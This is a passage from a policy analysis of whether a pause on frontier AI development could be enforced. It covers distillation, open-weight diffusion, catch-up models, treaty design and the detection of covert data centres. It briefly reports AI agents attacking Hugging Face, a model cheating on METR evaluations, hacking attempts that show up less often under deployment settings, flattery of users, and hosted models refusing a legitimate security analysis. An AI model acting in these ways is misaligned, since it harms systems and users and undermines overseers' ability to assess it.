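Hardware limits what people can do with the largest models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits per weight, the model fills 1.4 terabytes of memory, slightly more than the 1.28 terabytes on sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s, though sixteen H200s would hold it. Improving a model takes more memory than running it. The smaller gpt-oss-120b, however, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. So a government that controlled large clusters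 couldn't recall the biggest open-weight models, but it could still make them hard to use. It could do little about the smaller ones.

### Copying a hosted model through its answers

A developer who wants abilities that no open-weight model has yet can try to distil them from a hosted one. The developer sends the hosted model, called the teacher, a large number of tasks and keeps the good answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. The training software goes through each answer one token at a time and adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. In symbols, it minimises

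−Σₖ log p(tₖ | question, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁),

where tₖ is the k-th token of the teacher's answer and p is the probability that the student gives it.

Distillation saves a developer the cost of searching for good solutions. A developer using reinforcement learning pays for the compute spent on failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas a distiller buys finished solutions from a teacher model whose developer has already paid for the search.

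This can be cheap. As a rough estimate, suppose a developer collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each. At $25 per million tokens, the five billion tokens cost $125,000. Training a student model with 100 billion weights on them takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under three days. The run would be well below both of MIRI's FLOP limits, so a rule based on computation alone would not cover it.

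Distillation works when a developer copies its own model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models distilled from it. It is less clear whether Chinese developers have caught up by distilling American models. American companies have accused them of it, but a provider's records can show at most that somebody collected answers in bulk, not what the collector trained on them or how much better the resulting model became. The short lag is consistent with heavy distillation, but published research, hired staff and good engineering could also explain it.

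Distillation may copy some abilities badly. After the tests of Kimi K3, The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested in a headline that distillation may explain why the model did poorly at developing attacks. A hosted model with good safeguards won't supply many examples of working attacks, so a model trained on its outputs could learn general programming but little about developing attacks. But Moonshot may also have had less suitable data or put less effort into hacking, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

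Long tasks may be hard to copy too. A student model trained on successful answers gets few examples of recovering from a mistake. Over dozens of steps it will make its own mistakes, and each one can lead to a situation its training never covered. Many providers also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the student can learn from the conclusions but not from all of the reasoning behind them.

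The British tests are consistent with this. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. No one has established how much of GLM-5.2's ability came from distillation.

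A government could stop further distillation from a hosted model by having the provider switch it off. But developers could keep training on the answers they had already collected. Anyone who expected a pause would have an incentive to collect as many as possible beforehand.

### Using public models as research assistants

An outside developer can also use a public model for AI research, as the leading companies do with their own. How much the developer would gain depends on the kind of work. In October, Epoch AI tested whether six leading models could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the 11 realistic tasks, from building interactive data tools to designing research. Each model had its own workspace, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help.

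No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were roughly equal. The leading closed models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

The sample is small, with only eleven tasks from an organisation that studies AI rather than building it. Skilled staff at a developer would also correct the model's work instead of accepting its first attempt. Even so, the results suggest that most of the research help now available to outsiders comes from hosted models, which providers can still monitor or withdraw. A general lag of three or four months seems to make a bigger difference to usefulness when the work is research.

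Price, however, favors open-weight models. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. At that ratio, a developer could complete about 45 times as many tasks for the same money where an open-weight model is good enough, as it might be for routine coding and checking.

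Providers would struggle to block this use without also blocking legitimate work. A request to make a training program run faster could come from a university, a bank or a covert project, and the code might be identical, whereas a request for a working computer virus is suspicious whoever sends it. A covert project could also hide its purpose by dividing its work into ordinary programming tasks. Checking customers' identities would help somewhat, but Commey points out that well-funded groups can buy access through intermediaries.

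Hacking is easier to recognise than AI research, yet even the safeguards against it have blocked people they were supposed to protect. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Commey writes that hosted models rejected the material because it contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. A filter against AI research would probably block safety researchers in the same way, since their work during a pause would involve much of the same code as the work the pause forbids.

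### Does restricting access prevent leakage?

The obvious response is to stop releasing strong models to the public. Claude Mythos Preview offers a partial test of how much time that gains. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 without publishing its weights. By October, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165, but Lambert (2026) considers it to have reached the same level as Mythos Preview in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*.

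Withholding the weights therefore kept this level of ability out of general circulation for around half a year. It did not prevent leakage, but a delay of that length could matter a lot in a short pause. The case also shows the difficulty of restricting one model at a time. In the same month, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5, which scored 162, so would-be distillers had another teacher model of about the same ability.

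Commey built a mathematical model to work out which groups a restriction delays. Commey assumes that each group would eventually find a substitute for a withheld AI model, through theft, distillation, a foreign release or its own development. Each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, and these chances add up to a rate λ. A group with rate λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and the probability that it has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

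In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the many people and organisations that maintain and protect software. After a year, 1 − e^(−0.95) ≈ 61% of the adversaries would have a substitute, but only 1 − e^(−0.70) ≈ 50% of the defenders would. Publishing the model on the first day would raise both figures to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. In general, a restriction delays access more for defenders than for adversaries whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

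This alone doesn't make publication the better policy. Publishing a strong model gives its full power to casual wrongdoers, who have almost no other way to get one. Withholding it stops most of them. The analytical model also includes the harm from being unable to recall a release and the wider benefits of access, such as privacy and competition.

Commey then compared four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few safeguards. In the main example, the best choice was to give defenders 1.72 years of early access, but immediate publication with safeguards did almost as well. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and immediate publication with few safeguards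 in 6.8%.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often each policy would be right in practice, because Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the range of assumptions and in 32.3% when Commey widened it. The paper is more useful for its reasoning about who waits and for how long.

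That reasoning weakens the case for closing public access during a pause. Withholding models is most effective at stopping casual wrongdoers, but they lack the chips and staff to train a frontier model, so they pose little threat to a pause. The developers who do threaten it are well funded and determined, and restrictions delay them least. Independent safety researchers would probably be among those who lose most from closed access, and their work is one of the main reasons for pausing.

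By the same arithmetic, a broader agreement could delay adversaries for longer. Suppose foreign open-weight releases contribute 0.50 to the adversaries' rate of 0.95. If an international pause stopped those releases, the rate would fall to 0.45 and the average wait would rise from about 1.05 years to 2.2. A national pause could not do this, since the foreign releases would continue. Commey also works through the special case in which a rival already has an adequate substitute, so withholding the original no longer delays that rival.

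Gomes goes further and argues that restricting access to models can make AI less safe. In this "open-weight paradox", people who lose access to a model still want it, so they turn to unofficial tools, providers in other countries and smuggled hardware, where regulators can see less of what they do. Gomes is mainly concerned with countries that lack the chips to train their own models and, without open-weight models, would depend on a few foreign companies.

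Gomes mainly cites evidence of banned AI use and chip smuggling. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $500,000 for 16 chips, that would be about 5,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

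This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that closing public models would drive a large share of users underground. The surveyed employees used tools that were still openly sold, and the smugglers were evading controls on chips. The Hugging Face case is closer to what Gomes describes, since a security team moved its work from a hosted service to a private copy as soon as safeguards interfered. The switch was easy because Z.ai had already published the weights.

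Displacement also matters more for some uses than others. A student who switches from a hosted chatbot to a model on a laptop does not weaken a pause, but engineers who switch to a private copy for help with training code might, because the provider can no longer notice a suspicious pattern in their requests. Gomes accepts that restriction works better when people have a supervised alternative. By that reasoning, a government that wanted to limit new open-weight releases would do well to keep hosted models available, so that fewer people had an ordinary reason to look for unmonitored ones.

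### Catching up with the frontier and moving beyond it

Once a pause begins, the best models stop improving, and a developer outside the pause can catch up with them or surpass them. Public models give much clearer help with catching up than with surpassing them. Open weights contain existing abilities, and distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing one, so neither supplies an ability that no public model has.

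Catching up also takes less computing than leading did. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a general capability score of 150 and estimates that its training run took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it labels that estimate speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh as much. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely. Better methods probably account for much of the reduction, and distillation may account for some, but Epoch's figures don't show how much each contributed.

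If developers outside a pause could repeat this, they would match the frozen public models within months. They might still be behind the paused companies, whose internal models can be well ahead of their products. Outside developers would gain much less of that internal lead from public AI, because they can neither download nor query the internal models.

Developers can't get past the frontier by imitation alone, but reinforcement learning can take them further, because a program that checks whether a proof or a piece of code is correct will reward a better solution than any teacher model has produced. A developer could start from a strong open-weight model, train it on distilled answers where it is weak, and then use reinforcement learning to improve on both. Public AI would save the developer most of the work of catching up, but the developer would still need its own chips, training tasks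 and skilled researchers to go past the frontier.

Public models could contribute most directly to new progress by assisting research, and how much they would help depends on when the pause begins. In October the best public models were useful for programming but poor at designing experiments. A pause that froze them at that level would give outsiders fast help with routine work but leave the difficult decisions to people. Amodei expects AI to increasingly speed up its own development. If he is right, each month of delay before a pause would leave the public with models that are better at assisting research.

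## How does the spread of capability limit how long a pause can last?

A country that pauses has to consider how fast its rivals could catch up. Reducing the diffusion of capability from the leader delays rivals if they depend heavily on it, but does little if they depend mostly on their own work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of two rival countries to estimate roughly when a rival could catch up.

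### How a follower catches up

The model measures capability on a scale where 0 is AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Suppose the leader halts at 0 while the follower, six months behind at −0.0585, keeps going. The follower then advances each month at the rate

dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × 10^B + δ × (L − B).

The first part is the follower's own research and the second is diffusion from the leader.

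| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L and B | Capability of the leader and of the follower | 0 and −0.0585 at the start |
| a | Monthly speed of the follower's own research at the start, for a developer at level 0 | 0.001616 |
| e^(γt) | Growth in research speed as the follower installs more chips (t is the time in months) | Doubles every 12 months |
| 10^B | Help that better models give to research | Ten times greater at level 1 than at level 0 |
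| δ | Fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month | 0.1063 |

Gan assumes that a country's compute doubles every six months and that doubling research speed takes four times the compute, so research speed doubles only once a year.

At the start, the follower's own research adds 0.001616 × 10^(−0.0585) ≈ 0.0014 a month and diffusion adds 0.1063 × 0.0585 ≈ 0.0062, so diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan's paper does not calculate the effect of halving δ, but it follows from the same numbers. Diffusion would add only 0.0031 a month, and the follower's initial progress would fall from 0.0076 to 0.0045 a month, or by about 41%.

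The follower's catch-up time would change much less. In the full model, halving δ lengthens it from 12 months to 14.9, or by about a quarter. Diffusion closes a fraction of the remaining gap, so it slows as the follower gets closer, while the follower's own research speeds up. Solving the equation month by month shows that after six months the follower has closed about 60% of the gap and its own research contributes nearly as much as diffusion. Over the whole 12 months, diffusion closes about 54% of the gap. If diffusion stopped on the first day and the follower's own research stayed the same, the follower would catch up in about 20 months.

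In this scenario, closing public models could gain the leader at most eight months, and only if all diffusion went through them. Some of it goes through other channels, since Gan's δ covers all spread of algorithms and know-how, and nobody has measured the share that public models carry. If they carried half and a government could shut off that half completely, the gain would be about three months. If they carried a tenth, it would be roughly half a month. Copies of open-weight models already in circulation would reduce these gains. By comparison, Gan finds that measures that cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter, such as chip controls, would add a month and a half.

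The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are inputs to the model. Both come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August. The group judged that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. Gan chose a and δ to match these estimates, which gives the 81% diffusion share. The share is sensitive to the lead. In a simpler version of the model, with constant research speeds and the same 12-month catch-up time, it is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

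A follower catches up far faster if it has more chips. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even with no diffusion, so closing public models would gain nothing against such a rival.

If only the leader pauses, its catch-up advantage also determines how long the pause can last. In the main example, the leader can wait 12 months before the follower overtakes it. A pause under an international agreement could last longer because the follower would stop too, but then each country has to worry that the other is developing AI in secret.

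### Why the response window shrinks

Suppose both countries comply with the pause, so the follower stays six months behind. If the follower then starts a covert project, the leader has until that project catches up to the leader's paused level to discover it and restart development. Gan measures the leader's response window as the time the project takes to catch up, minus any delay in restarting.

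The time a covert project needs to catch up shrinks during the pause, even though nobody's models improve, because both countries keep installing chips. A project that starts after a year of compliance has four times the compute of one that starts on the first day, and its own research is twice as fast. In the main example, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. For a follower with as much compute as the leader, it falls from 4.4 months to 2.4 after one year. This is a larger percentage drop because that follower relies entirely on its own research, and more compute speeds up research but not diffusion.

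An inspection standard that works at the start can therefore fail later. In the main example, inspectors who take ten months to discover a covert project would catch one that began on the first day in time, but would catch one that began a year later only after it had overtaken the leader.

Public AI services can shorten a pause even if nothing leaks. With training halted, serving the public would be the main lawful reason for companies to keep buying chips, and a covert project could use any new chips it managed to divert. Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed but notes that a pause could change how much companies invest. If the stock of chips stopped growing, it would no longer bring the end of the pause closer. A pause that lets people keep using current models could therefore last longer if it also limited the chips available for serving them, although customers would eventually face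 a shortage.

### How long would two countries keep an agreement?

Gan combines the shrinking window with a game in which each country can comply or secretly advance. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 in an open race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time. If inspectors detect the advance in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0, as in an open race.

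Let m be the rate at which monitoring turns up a covert project, in findings per month, and w the response window. The chance that a project escapes detection throughout the window is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which requires m to be at least 0.383 ÷ w. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs. But monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056. Both conditions hold only while the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months. In the main example it falls below that in month 18.9.

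Cooperation is supportable until then, in Gan's sense that both countries could rationally join and comply. They could also rationally race from the beginning, so the date is an upper limit on how long a pause could last, not a forecast. The table shows how far the date moves when one assumption changes.

| Version of the example | Catch-up time that cooperation needs | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
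|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months | Never |

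Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. Cheaper monitoring helps more. With it, the agreement in Gan's example doesn't break down in month 31.8. The example assumes a 36-month pause, and a covert project started from month 31.8 onward couldn't catch up before the pause ended.

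Halving the cost of monitoring would also allow an agreement between countries with equal compute, because their initial window of 4.4 months is longer than the 3.4 months they would need. But by Gan's formula for that case, the agreement would last only about five months.

Deterring a country from cheating is also easier than catching it. At the start of the main example, the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable would have only a 32% chance of finding a covert project in time. Even the most monitoring both countries would pay for would miss it about half the time. To be 90% confident of catching a project within 12 months, a government would need about 3.5 times that maximum. Gan's result should therefore do little to reassure anyone who thinks one successful violation would be catastrophic.

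### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says the numbers are illustrative and that no evidence guides the values each country puts on survival and control. The dates depend heavily on the numbers chosen. The main example puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if both countries race and 10% if both pause. In the scenario that supplied the other inputs, those risks are 80% and 2.3%. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would keep waiting even if the other country cheated, until enough safety research had made restarting worthwhile. Cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan instead lowers the risk of unpaced development from 75% to 25%, cooperation is worth less and can be sustained only until month 0.1.

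Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as a rival passes its frozen frontier, which need not be true. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would still reach level 1 first if it resumed on schedule after 36 months. A temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it to do something decisive, such as launch a large cyberattack.

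Gan's model makes two other simplifications about public AI. It leaves out the gap between the leader's internal and public models, so diffusion can bring the follower up to the leader's best model, which public models alone could not do. It also assumes that a compliant follower stops adopting the leader's methods, which keeps the follower a fixed distance behind. If the follower's companies kept distilling hosted models during the pause, the follower would get closer to the leader even without a covert project, and the window would shrink faster than Gan calculates.

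The model starts at a level of capability that had not been reached by August, when the AI Futures Project's members gave median forecasts for it ranging from 2027 to 2030. Its numbers may not apply to an earlier pause, when AI models would contribute less to research. More compute still leaves less time to respond under most of these changes, but whether the limit is 10 months or 30 depends on inputs that nobody has measured.

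### The second clock

Gan's timeline is based on chips, but better algorithms also reduce how long a pause can last. A better training method or cleaner data lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. A training run that once needed 40,000 chips might need 10,000 a year or two later.

Barten and Koopmanschap (2026) conclude in *Is a pause enforceable?* that governments could probably enforce a pause for as long as a violation needs more than about 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. This threshold assumes that the operator doesn't try to hide the site. If the operator does, Barten and Koopmanschap can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also estimate that about a million chips may be unaccounted for worldwide, which sets a very rough upper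 limit on the largest secret cluster.

How long it takes to reach the 10,000-chip limit depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Three estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imply a factor of about 3 or 4. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a different method, tracking the smallest training run that had reached each of a series of scores on an index of AI ability between 2023 and 2025. The computation needed fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the scores were averaged. The post forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance of falling between 2 and 200.

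Estimates for individual scores ranged from a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year, which a critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also pointed out that later models may do better partly because developers tune them to the tests. Still, the disagreement was limited, since the critic agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catching up and forecast that reaching one particular score would take about 13 times less computation a year later.

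Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train at the start of a pause. The largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by early 2026. At the chip speed assumed in earlier sections, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would occupy 40,000 H100s for a year. The table shows how long algorithms would have to improve at these rates before smaller clusters could train the model in a year.

| Yearly reduction in computation | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
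|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 5.3 years | 11 years |
| 3 times | 15 months | 3.3 years | 7 years |
| 20 times | 5.5 months | 15 months | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 4 months | 11 months | 1.9 years |

The fast rates measure catching up with existing models. MIRI's post suggests this may be quicker partly because of distillation and partly because everyone knows the level is achievable. During a pause, the fast rates would apply to matching the frozen public models. Nobody would have a dangerous model to copy, however, so the slower rates are probably a better guide to how soon a covert project could build one on a small cluster.

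A pause might also slow improvements in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer and from learning to balance a model's size against the amount of training text. Both innovations help more in larger training runs. If that pattern continues, freezing the size of runs would slow the measured gains, and a small hidden cluster would benefit less from each innovation than a large one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Neither paper studied a pause. During one, a developer with plenty of chips for serving customers could still use some of them for experiments.

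*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a pause longer than a few months would probably need restrictions on research as well as on training runs. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because published methods, unlike chips, can't be seized. Enforcing the research restrictions would mean tracking the relatively few people who can advance the frontier, perhaps through regular interviews. This would work far less well if AI could do the research itself. Barnett would let people keep using existing models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous, but the paper's definition of that term includes models that could substantially help to develop dangerous ones. A public model that became good enough at AI research would meet that definition, and governments would then have to monitor its use on every cluster able to run it.

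Growth in compute and gains in efficiency also multiply each other. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year. If efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute would grow twelvefold, doubling about every 3.3 months. That is close to the version of Gan's example in which compute doubles every three months and cooperation ends in month 10.9. The comparison is rough, because better training methods may not speed up research in quite the same way as more chips, but it suggests that 18.9 months is optimistic for a pause that does not restrict algorithm research.

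### Designing a pause around breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed a similar problem by limiting the country's uranium and centrifuges so that it would always need at least a year to get enough material for a bomb. This period, called the breakout time, was meant to give other governments enough time to notice and respond. An AI pause could have the same aim. Its breakout time would be how long a skilled, well-funded covert project would need to get from the models the pause permits to one that could cause a catastrophe.

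Breakout time differs from Gan's response window, which ends when a follower reaches the capability level at which the leader paused. That level may be harmless in itself, in which case the world has longer to respond than Gan's window, though this may not reassure the leader.

Public models affect breakout time because developers can start from them. A strong AI model helps a developer build a stronger one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a country enrich the other half. In the earlier example of a dangerous model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a covert project with 10,000 H100s would need four years to train it from scratch. If the project could start from a downloaded model and do only a tenth of the computation, it would need about five months. Nobody knows what fraction of the work a public model would save, but one strong open-weight release could remove most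 of a pause's apparently comfortable margin.

A government could lengthen breakout time again by allowing fewer chips or permitting only weaker models. A stricter limit on one could make up for a looser limit on the other, so a pause that allowed stronger models might have to allow fewer chips. If someone published a more efficient training method during the pause, governments could lower the limit on clusters or withdraw the strongest hosted models.

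Withdrawing a model from the public is easier than proving that it no longer exists. Barnett describes verified deletion as an unsolved problem. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a company could have hidden a copy before inspectors arrived. Withdrawal would keep a hosted model away from outsiders who had not stolen it, but a rival government would have little assurance that the company or the company's own government could not use it. Withdrawal also could not lower the starting point below the capability of the best open-weight model already in circulation.

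The main weakness of breakout time as a rule is that someone has to estimate it. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody knows how far a given model is from a dangerous one. Progress may also accelerate, because each improvement makes the next one easier. Negotiators would therefore need a wide margin. If they aimed for a breakout time of three years and overestimated it by a factor of three, the actual time would be one year. With a target of one year, the same error would leave four months.

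### Getting out of a pause

Most proposals give more detail on how a pause would start than on how it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that ends when a specified condition is met. They mostly set a term or specify how a country can leave. Finke recommends a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. If the countries could not agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice.

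A five-year treaty would run far past any of the dates in Gan's examples. Governments could still agree to one, but they would need to review its monitoring well before the treaty ended and tighten that monitoring as the window shrank. Gan suggests either a detection standard that becomes stricter over time or an earlier scheduled restart.

The notice period could make cooperation end sooner if it also applied after cheating. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would want to stay ahead of an outsider that started building one. But in Gan's model, a country that had to wait four months before restarting would have four months less to respond. In the model's main example, cooperation could then be sustained only until about month 4 instead of month 18.9. A treaty should therefore let a country restart immediately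 once inspectors have confirmed a violation, and keep the notice period for ordinary withdrawals.

A limit on training computation can also become less effective while it remains in force. Finke points out that such a limit does not stop progress, because algorithms and data keep improving. If efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would achieve as much as a run about 240 times larger at the start. That larger run, 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is on the scale of the largest ones in early 2026. Companies could lawfully train and publish new models of that standard without any change to the treaty's limit. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the limit regularly or restrict research.

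Restarting may be dangerous, because unused compute builds up during a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that this compute could cause very fast progress once an agreement dissolves, so its own plan includes destroying compute if the deal fails. In Gan's model, the leader would take 18 months to get from level 0 to level 1 without a pause, but only 3.6 months after a three-year pause. Safety researchers would have had three more years to prepare, but they would have very little time to study each new model.

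Finke would reduce the shock by raising the limit in steps. The steps would need waiting periods between them, because a company with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, in about a day and a half. Capping compute growth during the pause would help more, and would also slow Gan's clock.

Public use could provide some evidence about when to take the next step. Current models would remain in use under Finke's plan, so a rise in serious incidents would be a reason to wait. A year with few serious incidents would be much weaker evidence that stronger models were safe, because they could fail in ways current ones can't. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to prolong a pause could cause incidents on purpose, and cites a database that attributed 211 of the 370 AI incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors.

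## Can users and outside researchers detect violations?

Outsiders could watch for violations of a pause by studying the public models for changes. They could also use those models to look for physical evidence, for instance by searching satellite images and customs records for chips and hidden data centres. Only the second method could find a project that never releases anything.

### Testing the models that people can use

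Independent testers such as METR, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis already keep a public record of what models can do. If a company put a much stronger model on sale during a pause, these testers would soon notice, whatever the company called it.

Small improvements are harder to detect. Suppose a tester gives a hosted model 500 new questions each month and it usually gets 70% right. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 2 percentage points, and the tester can't distinguish a gain of less than about 6 points from luck. With 10,000 questions a month, the threshold falls to about 1.3 points. Repeating the same questions would make the comparison more precise, but the company could then train on them.

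A company can get a higher score without breaking a ban on training. It can let the model reason for longer, give it better tools, or release a model that it finished before the pause. Testers can detect the higher score, but they need the company's records to find out what caused it.

Outsiders can more easily check that a model has stayed the same. Anyone can hash an open-weight model's file and compare the hash with the original's. Testers can ask a hosted model the same questions every day and look for changes in its answers. Users sometimes notice changes without testing, as they did when GPT-4o began to flatter them in 2025. But new safety filters and cheaper hardware can also change a hosted model's answers, even when the model itself is the same. A pause would therefore have to require companies to announce their updates, so that testers could focus on unannounced changes.

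Misbehaviour can also make test results hard to interpret. METR could not confidently assess the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often, Fortune (2026) reported in July. A tester in that position can report the cheating but can't say whether the model has become more capable.

Outsiders may also see much less misbehaviour than a company's staff. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into the computers around it during hacking tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If a model did this in 1% of internal runs, about 300 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a hundredth of that rate, the same chance would require about 30,000 runs. The public runs models far more than 30,000 times, but very few people give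 them hacking exercises.

No test of a public model can rule out secret training. A company that complied with a pause would keep selling the same model, and so could a company training a stronger one for its own use.

### Searching for data centres from outside

Outsiders can learn about a building they cannot enter. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts to run its computing equipment, and cost $6.4 billion.

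Epoch AI starts with satellite images, which show how much cooling equipment each building has, and from that estimates how much power the building can use. It then works out which chips Huawei probably installed, based on company disclosures and which chips were available at the time. Finally, it uses those chips' efficiency to convert power into computing capacity.

Analysts also have to decide whether a finished building is running. At Horinger they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and coloured streaks on the cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning when the satellite took the picture. For a building that was not yet running, they relied on a local government notice that it had passed a completion step in September, and allowed three more months for installing servers.

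These methods can miss what happens between images. Epoch AI recorded one building as unfinished on 12 May and running on 18 August, by which time the building had added the equivalent of 40,000 H100s. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take a year to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so a three-month gap would still leave time to respond. But they could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in under nine hours.

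Horinger was also easy to investigate in one respect, because nobody was hiding it. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government published updates on its progress. A covert project would try to avoid both. Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity doesn't show whether its chips are used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

Other public records can fill some of the gaps:

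| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | The approximate number of chips a company runs | Power may go to other equipment, or come from a private generator |
| Permits | A planned substation, generators or cooling plant | Ordinary data centres and factories need these too |
| Trade records | Chips entering a country | Smuggled chips are missing or carry a false label |
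| Job advertisements | A company hiring specialists in large training runs | Companies may hire ahead of a restart, or recruit privately |

Epoch AI already uses two of these. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how it converts OpenAI's annual power figures into computing capacity, using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year and the power each type needs. Its *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database that combines customs records with domestic production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are.

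AI models are useful here mainly because they can read more than any team of analysts. They can go through planning applications in every language and pick out a warehouse that has ordered far more cooling than a warehouse needs. But they can't help where there are no records to read. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered public data on more than 500 systems and still covered only an estimated 10–20% of the total. Many of the missing systems were probably not secret, so failing to find a site is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

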